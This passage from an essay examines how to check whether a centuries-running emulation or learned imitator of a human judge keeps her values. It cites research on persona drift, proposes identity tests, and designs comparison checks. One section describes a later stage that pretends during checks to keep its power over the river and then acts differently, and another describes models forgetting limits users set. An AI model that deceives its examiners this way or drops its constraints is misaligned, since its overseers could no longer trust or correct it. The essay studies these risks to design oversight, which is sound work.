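Other researchers have measured *persona drift*, in which a language model gradually departs from the character its developers or users gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One suggested cause is that the original instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is responding to, so they influence its responses less.

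The longest runs come from programming. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, one of them with 9,643 steps. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that their questions never affected the main session. A typical question was "What's your favorite programming language?" At the start of a session, a model would usually reply that it had no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer "Python".

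Ding and colleagues scored the replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant) and compared them with replies after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work. The average change ranged from an improvement of 0.15 to a drop of 0.83. Much of the drift had often appeared by the first measurement, and it did not grow steadily afterwards. A short reminder of the intended manner reversed it in nearly every model they measured, although control tests suggested that other interruptions might have worked too.

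This was mostly a change of manner, and an agent can change its manner without changing its aims. When the drifted models continued the same programming task, they chose their next actions more accurately than models without the history, probably because they still had the details of the task in their context. Lost constraints are a greater concern for the towns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research in which models gradually forgot the limits users had set and went back to their default behaviour. A learned imitator of the judge might likewise forget her rule about hearing both sides and slowly go back to behaving like the general-purpose model it was made from.

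Drift also varies with the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked drift through models' internal activity and found it most often in conversations about philosophy and in therapy-like ones, while programming conversations were generally stable. This is a concern for any plan to have a learned imitator spend centuries on moral philosophy.

None of this gives a rate of drift that one could extend to 300 years. If drift appears early and then levels off, a straight line through the first few hours would predict a total loss of character within days, while a line through the later hours would predict almost no change ever. In these experiments the model stays the same and only the text in front of it grows, so a new conversation removes the drift completely. An emulation would instead change as a brain does, through lasting changes in the connections between its simulated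 cells, which a new conversation would not undo. The experiments are better evidence about learned imitators, but even those would need to keep learning to deliberate for centuries, and the models tested did not learn during the experiments.

### Does it know which life it has lived?

Two proposals from 2026 address identity more directly. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) begins with two imaginary software engineers called Mara. Both are 30, come from Montana, and have the same education, hobbies and personality, but one has never been to Asia and the other lived in Kyoto for three years. A tester asks each where she found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. The first Mara should reject the question, and the second should answer from her own history.

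A model built only from their shared profile has no information about which Mara it is imitating, so it gives each answer with the same probability for both. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its chances of being right about each therefore add up to at most 1 and average at most one half. With *m* possible histories behind the same profile, the average is at most 1/*m*.

He and Yu tried a small version of the test with two pairs of invented people and 22 questions. On the ten questions that could distinguish the histories, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got none right with only the profile and about 92 percent right with the full history. The pilot is too small to rank the models, but it shows that the test can distinguish an imitation that has the relevant history from one that improvises.

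The most useful test questions for the judge's later stage are about changes of belief. Examiners could ask what it thought about water rights in year 60 and compare the reply with a sealed record from that year. It would fail if it wrongly claimed to have always held its present view. But the test measures accuracy of memory, so a later stage that had lost the judge's values could pass easily if it had kept all her memories. A later stage that had forgotten her trials might do badly even if it had kept her values.

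*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes a standard that allows for change. A person's life could have gone many ways, so it makes no sense to demand that a copy do exactly what the original later did. Brunet compares this to weather and climate. Nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead, but people know what kind of weather to expect in a given season. A good copy would likewise have the original's "climate", meaning that it would have the same range of likely responses to a given situation after a given history. It could diverge from the original's later life, but only in ways the original might have.

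Brunet would test this with several kinds of examiner, since a spouse or an old friend may notice things that a stranger would miss. An examiner who picks out the imitation only half the time is guessing. He would repeat the comparison for up to six months and measure how much the original person varied over the same period. He knew of no study that had followed an imitation this way for even a few weeks.

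The standard becomes very hard to apply over 300 years, because nobody can observe how the judge would have changed. Engineers could start ten emulations from the same scan, give them different experiences and see how far apart they ended up. That would give some idea of the range, but a fault in the scan would affect all ten. A more basic problem is that an imitation could meet the standard and still not deserve trust. The judge herself might have become cruel if she had lived for 300 years, and the towns would be foolish to trust an imitation that became cruel in the same way.

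### What the imitation thinks it is

The results of a check could also depend on what the imitation believes it is. An AI system can think of itself as a single conversation, as the trained model behind many conversations, or as a character that several models could play. In recent experiments, researchers told AI systems to adopt different identities of this kind and found that this could change their behaviour as much as giving them different goals.

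Addressing the later stage as "Your Honour" might therefore bring out the judge's old habits. Examiners should put the same disputes to several copies of it, telling some that they are the judge, some that they are her successor, and the rest nothing. If the decisions changed with the description, a good result under one description would be weak evidence of good results under the others.

Brunet suggests a related experiment for imitations that engineers can restore to an earlier state. Some imitations would believe that their mistakes could be undone and others would not, but the engineers would actually undo mistakes for only half of each group. He predicts that an imitation's caution would depend on what it believed, regardless of what the engineers did. If so, a later stage's behavior in a trial it thinks is harmless may reveal little about how it would act with the river at stake.

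### Keeping the original to compare

The most direct check would be to compare the later stage with the judge. She may have died or changed by then, so the engineers should store a copy of the original scan and leave it unrun. Researchers who study how advanced AI might hold an institution to its founders' values have similarly proposed preserving minds that understood those values so that later generations could consult them. A stored scan does not change if somebody protects it from damage and tampering, which should include denying the later stage access to it.

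Engineers could store the first version of a learned imitator and compare the later stage with it. But the comparison would show only how far the later stage had moved from the first version, and both could be wrong about the judge. The engineers would also have to test the first version against the judge while she was alive, using cases on which she differs from her colleagues.

To run a check, the engineers would pause the later stage and start several fresh copies from the scan. Each would decide the same difficult cases separately. The fresh copies would sometimes disagree with one another, just as people disagree with their own earlier answers, and the later stage should disagree with them no more often than that.

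Suppose the fresh copies agree with one another 90 percent of the time, and the later stage agrees with them 70 percent of the time. About 60 cases in each comparison would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A smaller change would take many more cases to detect. If the later stage agreed with the fresh copies 88 percent of the time, the examiners would need about 3,800 cases in each comparison. Neither the fresh copies nor the later stage could have seen the cases before.

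The later stage was supposed to learn something, so disagreement alone would not show that it had gone wrong. The fresh copies would next read its reasons, with able critics arguing the other side. To test whether the reasons themselves persuaded the copies, the examiners could ask the later stage to argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion and show that argument to a separate group of copies. If eight out of ten copies accepted the real conclusion and seven out of ten accepted its opposite, the approval would mostly reflect the later stage's skill at arguing.

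Examiners should test conduct separately, because interviews predicted behaviour in the money games poorly. They could borrow Ding and colleagues' method, copying the later stage mid-task and giving the copy what looks like an ordinary dispute. One town might offer the copy something it wants, or the copy might have an easy chance to skip the weaker side's evidence. Fresh copies of the judge should face the same temptations, in case she would have given in too.

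Checks need to be more frequent if the imitation runs fast. At 1,000 times human speed, a check every 30 days would be one check every 82 subjective years. To check once every subjective decade, the examiners would have to pause the imitation about every three and a half days.

If the copies are conscious, this procedure raises a moral problem. The examiners would wake people who remember the judge's whole life, set them to work on a report and then switch them off. Brunet discusses copies made for one limited task and warns that if such a copy has anything of its own at stake, ending it is a real ending. It might be kinder to ask the living judge first and wake a copy only when she cannot answer.

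### When the later stage knows the answers

The later stage remembers being the judge, or has read everything about her, so it can probably predict what a fresh copy would say. If it wanted to keep its power over the river, it could give those answers during the check and act differently afterwards.

How much a pass should raise the examiners' trust depends on how well an untrustworthy later stage can pretend. Suppose the examiners start with a 50 percent probability that the later stage is trustworthy, and a trustworthy one would pass the check 95 percent of the time. If an untrustworthy one would pass 20 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability to about 83 percent. If it can imitate the judge well enough to pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 51 percent. A failure would still be informative in both cases.

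Disguised tests of conduct are harder to fake if the later stage cannot tell them from real disputes. If it always suspects a test, it may behave well in real disputes too, which would suit the towns for as long as the suspicion lasted. But even if it passed 1,000 disguised tests in a row, its failure rate could still be 0.3 percent. The examiners would also learn little about how it would respond to a temptation too large to stage convincingly, such as permanent control of the whole river.

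Engineers could also compare activity inside the later stage of an emulation with activity inside a fresh copy as each listens to the losing side. *The Assistant Axis* measured a model's drift using its internal activity, which may be harder to fake than its words. But nobody can yet interpret such activity well enough to tell whether a mind cares about fairness, and after 300 years of learning, the same concern might involve quite different cells.

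Even an honest later stage might reach an answer that the fresh copies could not follow. If the answer were a mathematical proof, a simple program could check each step. If it included a forecast of next year's rainfall, the towns could wait and compare the forecast with the rain that fell. Neither method works for the claim that one town's need for water should count for more than another's history of using it. The fresh copies could study for longer, but a copy that studied for fifty years would itself be a later stage, and the examiners would need another fresh copy to check it.
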